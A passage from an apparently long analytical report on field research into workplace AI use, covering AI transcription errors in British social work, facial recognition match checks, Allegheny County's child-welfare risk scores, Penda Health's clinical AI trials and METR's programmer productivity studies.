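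Much of the confusion came from words that seemed clear to the client. Freelancers considered drafting an email a minor task, but clients considered it a major one if the email was going to a customer, so a freelancer told to use AI "for minor tasks" could break the rule in good faith. Other policies used terms like "common sense" or "human judgment", and some that supposedly banned AI still allowed it for administrative work.

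The freelancers said in a survey that they planned to use AI in line with their own reading of each policy, which suggests that clearer wording would help. But what they do in practice may differ from what they said. In earlier interviews with other freelancers, one said it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission.

Rules about disclosure were no clearer. A quarter of clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Many freelancers saw no need, since 63.5% believed clients could usually tell. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in spotting AI at 3.11 out of 5. Clients who banned AI wanted to hear about any breach, but freelancers often thought that admitting one would only confirm their misconduct. An employer that relies on staff to declare their AI use may therefore get the least reliable figures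 where it has banned AI.

Employees can ask a manager or a colleague what a rule means, so they may understand a policy better than freelancers do. A researcher can check how well staff understand it in an afternoon by giving ten of them the policy and half a dozen concrete cases, such as an email to a customer, and comparing their answers with the policy author's.

### AI transcription in social work

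Nearly everyone in British social work seems to know that they must check what AI writes, but they don't agree on what a check involves, according to *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. The report draws on 39 interviews about AI tools that record conversations and turn them into official documents. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with council managers and experts from industry and universities. According to a commentary on the report by CASCAIDr (2026), the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025.

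These tools had spread quickly. Parker (2026), an associate director of the Institute, writes in an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities used one of them in 2025. Parker adds that social workers were spending only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they supported, largely because of paperwork.

Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said that the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, describes one who no longer turns on a laptop at weekends or late at night, and another who could see four times as many people in a month. Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that people felt more present in meetings because they no longer had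 to take notes, and that neurodivergent staff found the work more manageable.

The tools also made errors, some of them serious. One tool wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned. The social worker noticed and removed the statement before it reached the council's system. The worker's account does not support the claim by CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group, that such warnings had appeared in official records. CARE also quotes a worker whose tool wrote about "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child had been talking about their parents fighting.

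Other mistakes did get through. One social worker had seen wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat on a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the summary properly. Several workers also found the tone too formal and academic, and one called the way a tool referred to children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Everyone who spoke to the Institute was confident that they caught the errors in their own records, yet some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, or some may have been overconfident, since people do not know about the errors they miss.

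The time they spent checking varied widely. Some spent two minutes scanning the summary for glaring mistakes, then pasted it into the case system. Others went through it line by line, and a few of these said the tool saved them no time. Both groups could truthfully say they had checked the output, so a rule needs to be restated more precisely before anyone measures whether staff follow it.

Rules on when to use the tools also differed. Some councils banned them from statutory work, which includes formal assessments that the law requires, while others allowed or encouraged their use. Some police forces prohibited AI transcription in meetings that social workers also attended, so a worker could follow the council's policy and still break another agency's. Training was uneven, and some staff felt they had received too little to benefit from the tools. CASCAIDr, which advises people on their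 legal rights to care, reports that the Institute wants training to cover invented statements, bias, language and consent as well as general digital skills.

### Who answers for the record

The social workers accepted full responsibility for what they filed. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that their professional body, the British Association of Social Workers, also held the worker who uses the tool accountable, but urged employers to provide training and clear guidance.

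It makes sense for the person who attended a meeting to check the record of it, because nobody else can know whether the client mentioned suicide. But a rule that leaves all the checking to that person will miss faults that are hard to see in a single record. A slight, persistent gender bias in the summaries, an example Parker gives, would be as hard to see in one record as the racial bias in the algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Councils and suppliers are better placed to compare the large numbers of records needed to find such a bias.

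The consequences can extend well beyond the social work team, because courts use these records when deciding where a child should live. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reported a warning in September that the tools were affecting the integrity of written documents. Bruff pointed out that it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care.

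The checking rule also matters to people who receive care. Jed Meers of the University of York described to the same webinar an experiment in which English carers read different versions of a social care assessment. In one, a social worker took notes by hand. In another, a social worker checked an AI summary, and the third did not mention a check. Carers' opinion of the process was much lower when no check was mentioned, and on some measures they preferred the checked AI summary to handwritten notes. If a council promises clients a human check but leaves no time for it, their consent rests on a false promise.

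### What the councils measured

The councils mostly evaluated the tools by how much time they saved. They tracked hours, completed assessments, visits and waiting lists, and managers felt pressure to show a return on the money spent. A few better-resourced councils used broader measures, and some asked people who had grown up in care for their views. But the Institute found very little evidence about how the tools affected decisions or the people receiving care. It called the prevailing approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

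Measuring only time saved can make riskier practice look more successful, because a worker who skims each summary for two minutes saves more time than one who spends an hour checking it. An evaluator could avoid this by timing the checks separately and assessing a sample of the filed records for accuracy.

Some of the saved time may also go to other work. One manager wanted to know whether the tools would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Suppose a visit takes an hour and writing it up by hand takes two, for a total of three hours. With AI, the record takes 45 minutes, including 30 for checking. Two visits and their records then take three and a half hours, half an hour more than one visit and its record took before. The worker can make up the difference by skipping one of the two checks.

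Most of the social workers told the Institute that they could still decide how to use the time they saved, though one team leader thought that targets might change this. Morgan said that Dumfries and Galloway had not bought its tool to cut costs, but knew of other areas that had used the time to give social workers more cases. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reported in November 2026 that an AI tool could help replace the posts that Worcestershire was cutting. A researcher who visits a council before and after such a change could see whether social workers still have time for checking.

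### What observation would add

The Ada Lovelace Institute used interviews and an expert workshop, according to its project page, *Transcribing trust*. Interviews were a good way to discover how differently staff understood "checking". But people can be wrong about their own behaviour, as one Allegheny screener was, so interviews cannot establish how long anyone spent on a check. They also cannot show what share of records contain errors or how many of those errors staff catch.

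They also don't show whether the records are worse than before. Parker accepts that when staff use the tools responsibly, the results may be at least as good as an overworked social worker's own notes. Handwritten notes contain mistakes and omissions too, and nobody had a recording to compare them with.

A follow-up study could settle much of this in one council. With the clients' consent, researchers would take perhaps 100 recorded meetings and compare each recording with the AI's draft and the record the worker filed. This would show how many errors the tool makes and how many of them workers correct before filing. As a baseline, some workers would write up their recorded meetings without the AI. The researchers would also sit with a few workers as they filed their records, to see what a computer log would miss.

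The sample would have to include people who had stopped using the tools. The Institute mainly interviewed social workers with experience of them. Those who had tried a tool and given it up, or had refused from the start, may have had different reasons for concern.

### Checking facial recognition matches

Police forces that use facial recognition similarly require an officer to assess the software's match before acting on it. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched officers apply this rule in London for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They attended six of the force's ten trials, in which cameras scanned passers-by and alerted officers when a face resembled one on a watchlist.

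The software produced 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to act on the other 26, but lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22, and identity checks showed that eight had been matched correctly and 14 incorrectly. The human check therefore helped somewhat, but most of the people stopped were still not those on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray found that officers verified matches inconsistently and tended to presume that they should intervene.

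The Metropolitan Police objected to the report's "negative and unbalanced tone". It preferred to divide the false matches by all the faces the cameras had scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Both calculations can be correct. The force's figure measures the risk to someone walking past the camera. Only the 14 out of 22 figure tests the checking rule, because it measures how well the officers' judgement protected people once the software had flagged them.

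The software now appears to be much more accurate. By the force's own count, its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised about 2,000 alerts. Ten were false, eight of them involving Black people. Better software does not make the rule easier to follow, because an officer who sees roughly one false alert in 200 gets little practice at rejecting them and has good reason to expect the next alert to be correct. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, so many officers will be new to the task. It was also consulting on a legal framework specific to the technology.

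American detectives more often use facial recognition after a crime, to compare an image from a security camera with a database of photographs. Many departments treat a match as a lead that officers must corroborate before making an arrest. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), reporters at the *Washington Post* examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those 15 departments had policies requiring such evidence. In one report, police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

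The reporters also reviewed eight known wrongful arrests that followed a match. Ordinary police work, such as checking an alibi, could have cleared some of these people before the arrest. The 23 departments were ones with detailed records, so the findings do not give a national rate. But written files were enough to show that officers had broken the rule, without anyone watching them work.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as corroboration of a facial recognition match. A detective may put the suspect's photograph in a line-up and treat a witness's choice as independent evidence. But the software selected that person for looking like the culprit, so an honest witness may well make the same mistake. Detroit's police accepted a stricter rule in 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit brought by Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested after a false match. Officers may no longer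 arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. The settlement also requires training and an audit of earlier cases in which the police used the technology to obtain a warrant. An auditor can check compliance with the new rule by looking in the case file for other evidence against the suspect dated before the line-up.

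## Measuring how often a problem occurs and finding its cause

An auditor who reads police case files can count how often officers break a rule, but cannot tell from the count why they break it. Observation is more useful for explaining such behaviour than for measuring how common it is. A researcher sitting beside a pharmacist may see how a target leads the pharmacist to leave an alarm unread, but needs records of many more prescriptions to learn how often that happens. Testing whether the target is the cause usually takes a planned or natural experiment.

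### How much 32 calls can reveal

Kawakami's team watched screeners at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline take 32 calls. Suppose the team had picked those calls at random. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of all calls, the chance that all 32 are free of it is (1 − *p*)³², so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)³².

Only seven of the calls led to a recommendation that used the risk score, so the sample for measuring problems with how staff use the score is even smaller.

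| How common the problem is | Chance of seeing it in 32 calls | Chance of seeing it in 7 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call in 10 | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| 1 call in 100 | 27.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 call in 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.7% |

A researcher who sees no sign of a problem in 32 calls can conclude little more than that it is probably not very common. Even a problem that affects 9% of calls has about a one in 20 chance of not appearing in any of the 32. If the problem appears in one call, its estimated frequency is about 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.1% to 16%.

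A researcher would need to watch 299 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a problem that occurs in one call in 100. The Allegheny fieldwork took roughly 47 minutes of observation per call, so this would take more than 230 hours. A problem that occurs in one call in 1,000 would require 2,995 calls and over 2,300 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The county's computers already hold records of far more than 2,995 calls.

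These figures are also optimistic, because field samples are not random and researchers come on the days and shifts the office agrees to. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), who describe the same visits in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, took care not to burden busy staff, but staff are probably most likely to skip a check when they are busy. The visits also took place in July 2021, when many screeners worked from home because of the pandemic.

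Calls taken by the same person also tend to resemble each other. If one of nine screeners skips a check on every call and the other eight never skip it, a researcher who doesn't sit with that screener will miss the problem, however many calls they observe. A researcher who asks to see difficult cases will see problems more often than they normally occur.

Seeing a problem once can still be valuable, because the researcher then knows what to search for in the records. Without some reason to suspect that recommendations changed after a screener ran the tool, nobody would think to look for those changes.

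### A fault that worked like an experiment

In Allegheny County, a software fault showed hotline staff wrong scores about real children. Researchers could not ethically have done this to see how staff would respond, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that changes something for some cases but not others.

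During the tool's first 17 months, some database searches returned zero when a family did have a record, so the tool calculated those families' scores from incomplete information. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores calculated correctly afterwards, for 11,802 reports that staff were free to investigate or close. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

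Staff did not follow the tool blindly, which would have meant investigating the same share of reports at each displayed score, whether the score was right or wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30% of the rest. The families' later treatment suggests that staff had good reason. Among the investigated reports in that range, the agency offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others. The caseworkers who carried out the investigations never saw the score.

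Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool displayed as "mandatory" investigations and 57% of those that the fault had put in that category by mistake, compared with about 45% of reports overall. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later analysed the same fault with regression models in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that staff showed a slight automation bias (a tendency to follow a computer despite information that it is wrong) where closing a report required a supervisor's approval. Staff nevertheless overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

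The fault did not affect families at random, because it could erase a family's history only if there was one. Staff could still open the correct records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had this access and had learned the job before the tool existed. A recruit who has always worked with a score might not do as well.

The records also don't show whether a screener noticed that a score was wrong or had already decided and paid the score no attention. Staff as a group did pay attention to the tool, however. Among reports whose true score met the threshold for a mandatory investigation, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall rate of investigations hardly changed.

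### Overrides and the gap between Black and white children

If staff often override the score, their overrides may change which families the county investigates. Using records of 39,429 children reported to the county between January 2015 and May 2018, Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions after the tool's introduction with a policy of simply investigating every child who scored 15 or more. This policy is hypothetical, because the county has never let the tool decide by itself. The researchers chose 15 because the tool labelled such scores high risk and because the policy would have led to about as many investigations as the staff's decisions did.

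The score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, but the actual gap was nine points. The table shows how the overrides account for the difference. Each figure is a percentage of all children of that race.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated if the score alone decided | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| High score, but staff closed the report | −22.3 | −17.6 |
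| Lower score, but staff investigated | +13.1 | +19.5 |
| Actually investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(Cheng and colleagues print 29.5% where the table has 19.5, but only 19.5 fits their totals.)

Staff closed 31% of the reports on high-scoring Black children and 35% of those on high-scoring white children, so they were not more willing to disregard a high score when the child was Black. Their decisions still narrowed the racial gap because they often disagreed with the tool and many more Black children had high scores. Black children's high scores also met the mandatory threshold more often, which may explain why staff closed a slightly smaller share of their reports.

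A narrower gap also doesn't prove that staff used good judgement. They departed from the hypothetical policy in about 36% of cases. If they had done so at random, the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to 20 × (1 − 2 × 0.36), or less than six points. Evidence that their overrides were informed has to come from other sources, such as the software fault and the fieldwork.

Cheng and colleagues showed their figures to hotline staff and asked them to explain the results. Staff were not surprised that the tool would have produced a larger gap, according to a blog post with the same title as the paper from GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. They thought the tool gave too high a score to families with a long history with public services, the courts or the agency itself, which Black families more often have. In one case the researchers observed, the score was 20, but the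 child was already in custody and the screener saw no point in investigating the family.

Some staff said they deliberately took account of racial bias in who gets reported. Others were simply judging each case, and one supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them in 2021 for decisions made between 2016 and 2018. The staff had also just seen a chart that made them look good. Asking them first how they handled families with long histories, and showing them the chart afterwards, would have been a stronger test.

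### What changed when the county sent new data

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that they had used the wrong data. Some children had more than one identification number, and the county recommended a different way of excluding reports on which staff had no choice. In their *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation. The number of records from after the tool's introduction fell by almost a third.

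| | First analysis | Extended Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Records after the tool's introduction | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Gap if the score alone decided | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Actual gap with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy of the score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held in the second analysis, where the actual gap was still about 11 points smaller than the one the score would have produced. But the gap fell by only 0.7 points after the tool's introduction, compared with 2.3 in the first analysis. Such a small change is weak support for the county's claim, based on an earlier study, that the tool reduced racial disparities, particularly as other policies changed around the same time. The first analysis had also shown a rise of about ten points in the share of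 children investigated, which disappeared in the second.

The score had seemed more accurate than the staff, but now seemed slightly less accurate than they were. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

The measure of accuracy was doubtful in any case. It counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or if somebody reported the family again within two months. But investigating a family makes removal more likely, and staff were judging the child's immediate safety rather than the likelihood of either outcome.

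Anyone using an organisation's records should therefore ask the people who maintain them to check the identifiers and exclusions before the analysis begins. Repeating the analysis with a second reasonable set of exclusions is also worthwhile, because a result that changes sign, as the accuracy comparison did, is too fragile to act on.

### Could pressure to follow the score widen the gap?

The records show that overrides narrowed the racial gap. The fieldwork found that some staff felt pressure not to override the tool too often, which the records don't cover. But accounts from 13 people cannot show how overrides affected thousands of children. Together, these findings suggest that pressure against overriding could widen the gap by bringing decisions closer to the score's recommendations.

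A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. The pressure concerned the mandatory investigations, a category that covered 36.9% of Black children and 22.5% of white children in the first analysis. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors closed 21% of these cases. Suppose pressure had stopped them from closing any, and that they had previously closed the same share for both races:

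- Black children: 21% × 36.9 = 7.7 points more investigated
- White children: 21% × 22.5 = 4.7 points more investigated

The gap would have grown by three points, from nine to 12. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff closed 34% of such cases, and at that rate it would have grown by about five points. Such an increase would be serious for the families concerned, but well short of a return to the 20-point gap. These estimates also assume that the pressure eliminated every override, whereas staff described something milder.

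Pressure to follow low scores might have a different effect. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The experiment compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, while the Allegheny study by Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had a score with the score alone. Both results can be true if the tool helps staff avoid some mistakes and staff correct some of the tool's.

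The old figures may not apply to the current tool, because the county replaced the model in 2018 and has since changed its rules. A racial gap may also be justified. If Black children in the county were in greater danger, perhaps because their families were poorer, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues did not separate justified differences from unjustified ones. Overrides also do not always narrow racial gaps, since judges' overrides in Kentucky's bail courts appear to have widened one.

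The county plans to give screeners individual feedback on their overrides, and could test the inference by starting with a randomly chosen half of them. If those screeners overrode the tool less often and the racial gap in their recommendations grew, the feedback would be the likely cause. The county should also check what happened to the children in the reports screeners closed, since fewer overrides could be an improvement if staff had been overriding the tool badly.

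### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran an experiment of this kind. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. In 2024 Penda gave them an AI tool that commented on a visit when they pressed a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* examined this early version by combining computer records of all consultations between February and October 2024 with the views of 42 staff.

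The next version, AI Consult, started automatically. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore the advice. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025.

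Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

The tool had much less effect in its first month. Penda could see this because it also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing clinicians the alerts made little difference to whether they resolved them.

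Penda's staff went to every clinic and watched clinicians at work. They found that alerts often arrived too late to be useful, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Testing before the launch had not revealed the slowdown. Penda rewrote the software so that it responded in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and Penda coached them to write them during the visit.

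From March, respected colleagues at each clinic helped others use the tool. Penda also told clinicians what share of their own visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they compared with their peers.

| | First month | Main period, from March |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an unresolved red alert, tool visible | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits with an unresolved red alert, tool hidden | 35–40% at the start | Stayed at about 40% |
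| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |

The clinicians used GPT-4o throughout, so a test of the underlying model would have given the same result in both periods. In the first month, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not appear reliably at that time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

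This is good evidence that support resources affect how much people benefit from a model, but it does not show which kind of support mattered most. Penda improved the software and began the coaching at around the same time, while clinicians were also becoming more familiar with the tool. The 95% confidence intervals for the reduction in treatment errors also overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% for the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% for the main period). The reduction in errors over which diagnostic tests to order was slightly larger in the first month than in the main period. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda could have given all clinicians the same fast software and coached a random half of them.

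Penda's feedback on unresolved alerts could discourage staff from rejecting bad advice, as could the monthly meetings about overrides in Allegheny County. One clinician complained that the tool showed red for an injection even after the notes explained that the patient could not keep medicine down. A clinic that tracks unresolved alerts should check a sample of them to see how often the clinician was right.

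### How far to trust the result

The random assignment and blind ratings make the error reductions fairly credible. But the doctors judged care from the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better notes. When two doctors rated the same visit, they also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

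Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda lacked answers for about 60% of patients. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. If a clinic adopted the tool without allowing for the extra time, it might see fewer patients, or its clinicians might rush past the alerts.

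OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Almost all the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. OpenAI presents the study as a response to a "model-implementation gap", the difference between what models can do and how people use them in practice. That diagnosis suits OpenAI's commercial interests because it sells models, but the first month's results support it. Korom and colleagues also reported finding no clear benefit to patients and described the deaths in some detail. The staff survey is less convincing. Every respondent with access to the tool said it had improved care, but more than a third of clinicians with access did not reply.

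### The second trial at Penda

A mostly different team then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial began four days after the first study ended. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and again assigned clinicians at random, 52 with the tool and 51 without.

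The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Any benefit is therefore probably small.

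Independent Kenyan doctors judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, which agrees with the first study. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, states that patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly, but a manager who read only the headline could easily assume that patients had recovered better too.

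The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so more coaching might have led to better results. Comparing the two studies does not show whether it would have, because they measured the response to alerts differently and clinicians in the second had probably received the coaching in the first. Some clinicians in the second study's comparison group had probably used the tool during the first. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller than in clinics where nobody had used it.

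This trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and neither the foundation nor OpenAI had a role in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients. Rare benefits are as hard to count as rare harms. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with helping her find a defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If Njeri had sent the child home, the trial's method would probably have recorded a failure only if the defect had been discovered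 within 14 days.

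## When a field study is too slow, and faster substitutes

The second trial at Penda began in the spring of 2025, and its results came out in June 2026. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't wait that long, and a clinic deciding on a purchase may not be able to either. But researchers often spend only a short time in the field. Much of the delay comes from getting access beforehand and from analysis and publication afterwards, and an organisation can avoid some of that.

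### How long the studies took

| Study | Time in the field | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes in one office | February to June 1991 | 1992, at least six months after the fieldwork |
| Allegheny hotline | 37.5 hours over two weeks in July 2021 | 2022, at least five months after the fieldwork |
| AI transcription in social work | 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025 | February 2026, a few months after the interviews |
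| Penda's second trial | Began in spring 2025 and followed each patient for 14 days | June 2026, more than a year after the start |

The Allegheny researchers spent about one working week watching and interviewing people, and readers waited at least another 20 weeks for the results. Other studies need longer on site. Google's team visited the Thai clinics over eight months.

These dates leave out the time needed to gain access, which is hard to predict. *The Uses of Ethnography* (2008), by researchers who had studied air traffic controllers and software engineers, reports that one software company cancelled a project they had hoped to follow. The manager of another team there was reluctant to let a fieldworker watch people who were already under pressure.

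An organisation that studies its own staff can skip much of this negotiation and need not wait for publication. Google's researchers got the Thai referral policy changed while they were still visiting clinics. The delay that matters to a deployer is the time between the first request for access and the first useful report, which could be a two-page memo at the end of the first week.

Models can still change faster than that. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, noted that day that Google's releases were still accelerating. At that rate, Google would release another dozen in five months, the shortest possible gap between the Allegheny fieldwork and the appearance of its results. The pace is uneven, however. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September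 that Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, a larger model it had promised for June.

Counting releases also exaggerates the problem. The last of the four models, Gemini 4 Neon, was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, so most of what a researcher had learned in an office using Carbon would probably still apply. Deployers often keep using a model long after its developer has released a better one. Penda used GPT-4o throughout its first study, and Allegheny County kept its original model for about two years.

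Before starting, a researcher should therefore ask the deployer when it next expects to change the system. The deployer may not know. Suppliers can update a model accessed over the internet without announcing the change (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI interview?*), so the field notes should record the model's version and settings at every visit.

### Which findings expire

A new model can make some findings obsolete overnight and leave others untouched. It depends on what caused the behaviour the researcher saw.

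| Finding | What could make it out of date | A quick way to recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| A transcription tool invents signs of suicidal thoughts | A new model or new settings | Run the same recordings through the new version |
| Alerts arrive after the clinician has decided | Faster software, or more users at once | Time a few dozen alerts at the busiest hour |
| Staff follow scores they doubt because managers discuss their overrides | A change of managers, targets or meetings | Ask several workers about their last disagreement with the score |
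| Staff have too little time to check summaries | More staff, fewer cases or shorter checks | Time the checks and compare them with the schedule |
| A bank worker has to explain refusals made by software | A new appeals procedure or a change in the law | Follow one complaint from start to finish |

The last three findings concern incentives, staffing and accountability. Replacing the model does not remove these, so the findings may hold for longer, though not permanently. A manager can abolish a target in an afternoon, even in a hospital that keeps the same software for years.

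A new model can also change how people respond to an old rule. If the share of a drug checker's alarms that are false falls from nine in ten to one in ten, pharmacists have much better reason to read each alarm, even though their target for prescriptions per hour is the same. If a transcription tool makes one serious error in 1,000 summaries instead of one in 20, staff have less reason to expect an error and may check less carefully. Staff in both workplaces would still be short of time, but the consequences would differ, so a researcher who found such a shortage should measure the harm again after the model changes.

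### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how much AI tools speed up programmers, in early 2025 and again from August of that year. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Its 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to those projects for five years on average.

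The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%.

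METR (2026) then repeated the trial with newer tools. Its 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning programmers | Follow-up, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning programmers, AI lengthened tasks in the first study but appeared to shorten them about a year later. Both confidence intervals in the follow-up include zero, so these results alone do not show that AI saved time. But METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured, because the programmers who expected most from AI were the least willing to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had also held back some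 tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Anyone who still relied on the 19% slowdown in 2026 would therefore probably have been wrong. Better models may not explain the whole change. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour and recruited from a wider range of projects, and participants increasingly used agents. Some worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, which made it hard to measure how long either task took.

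The first trial's finding about self-estimates may have held up better. The programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, and METR still warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. The error may have shrunk since then, but METR has not published a new measurement of it. A manager who asks staff how much time AI saves them should still check some of the answers against recorded times, whichever model the staff use.

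The two trials support only part of the claim that findings about organisations last longer than findings about tools. They show how quickly a measurement of a tool's effect can go out of date, but METR did not study targets, staffing or accountability. The evidence on those comes from separate cases, such as the shortage of training at Price Waterhouse in 1991 and in some British social work teams in 2025. These cases show the same kind of problem 34 years apart, but nobody followed one organisation through the changes of software in between.

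METR's method also became harder to use as AI spread. Once staff refuse to work without a tool, an organisation can no longer measure how they would have done without it, which is another reason to collect a baseline before the rollout.

### Short visits

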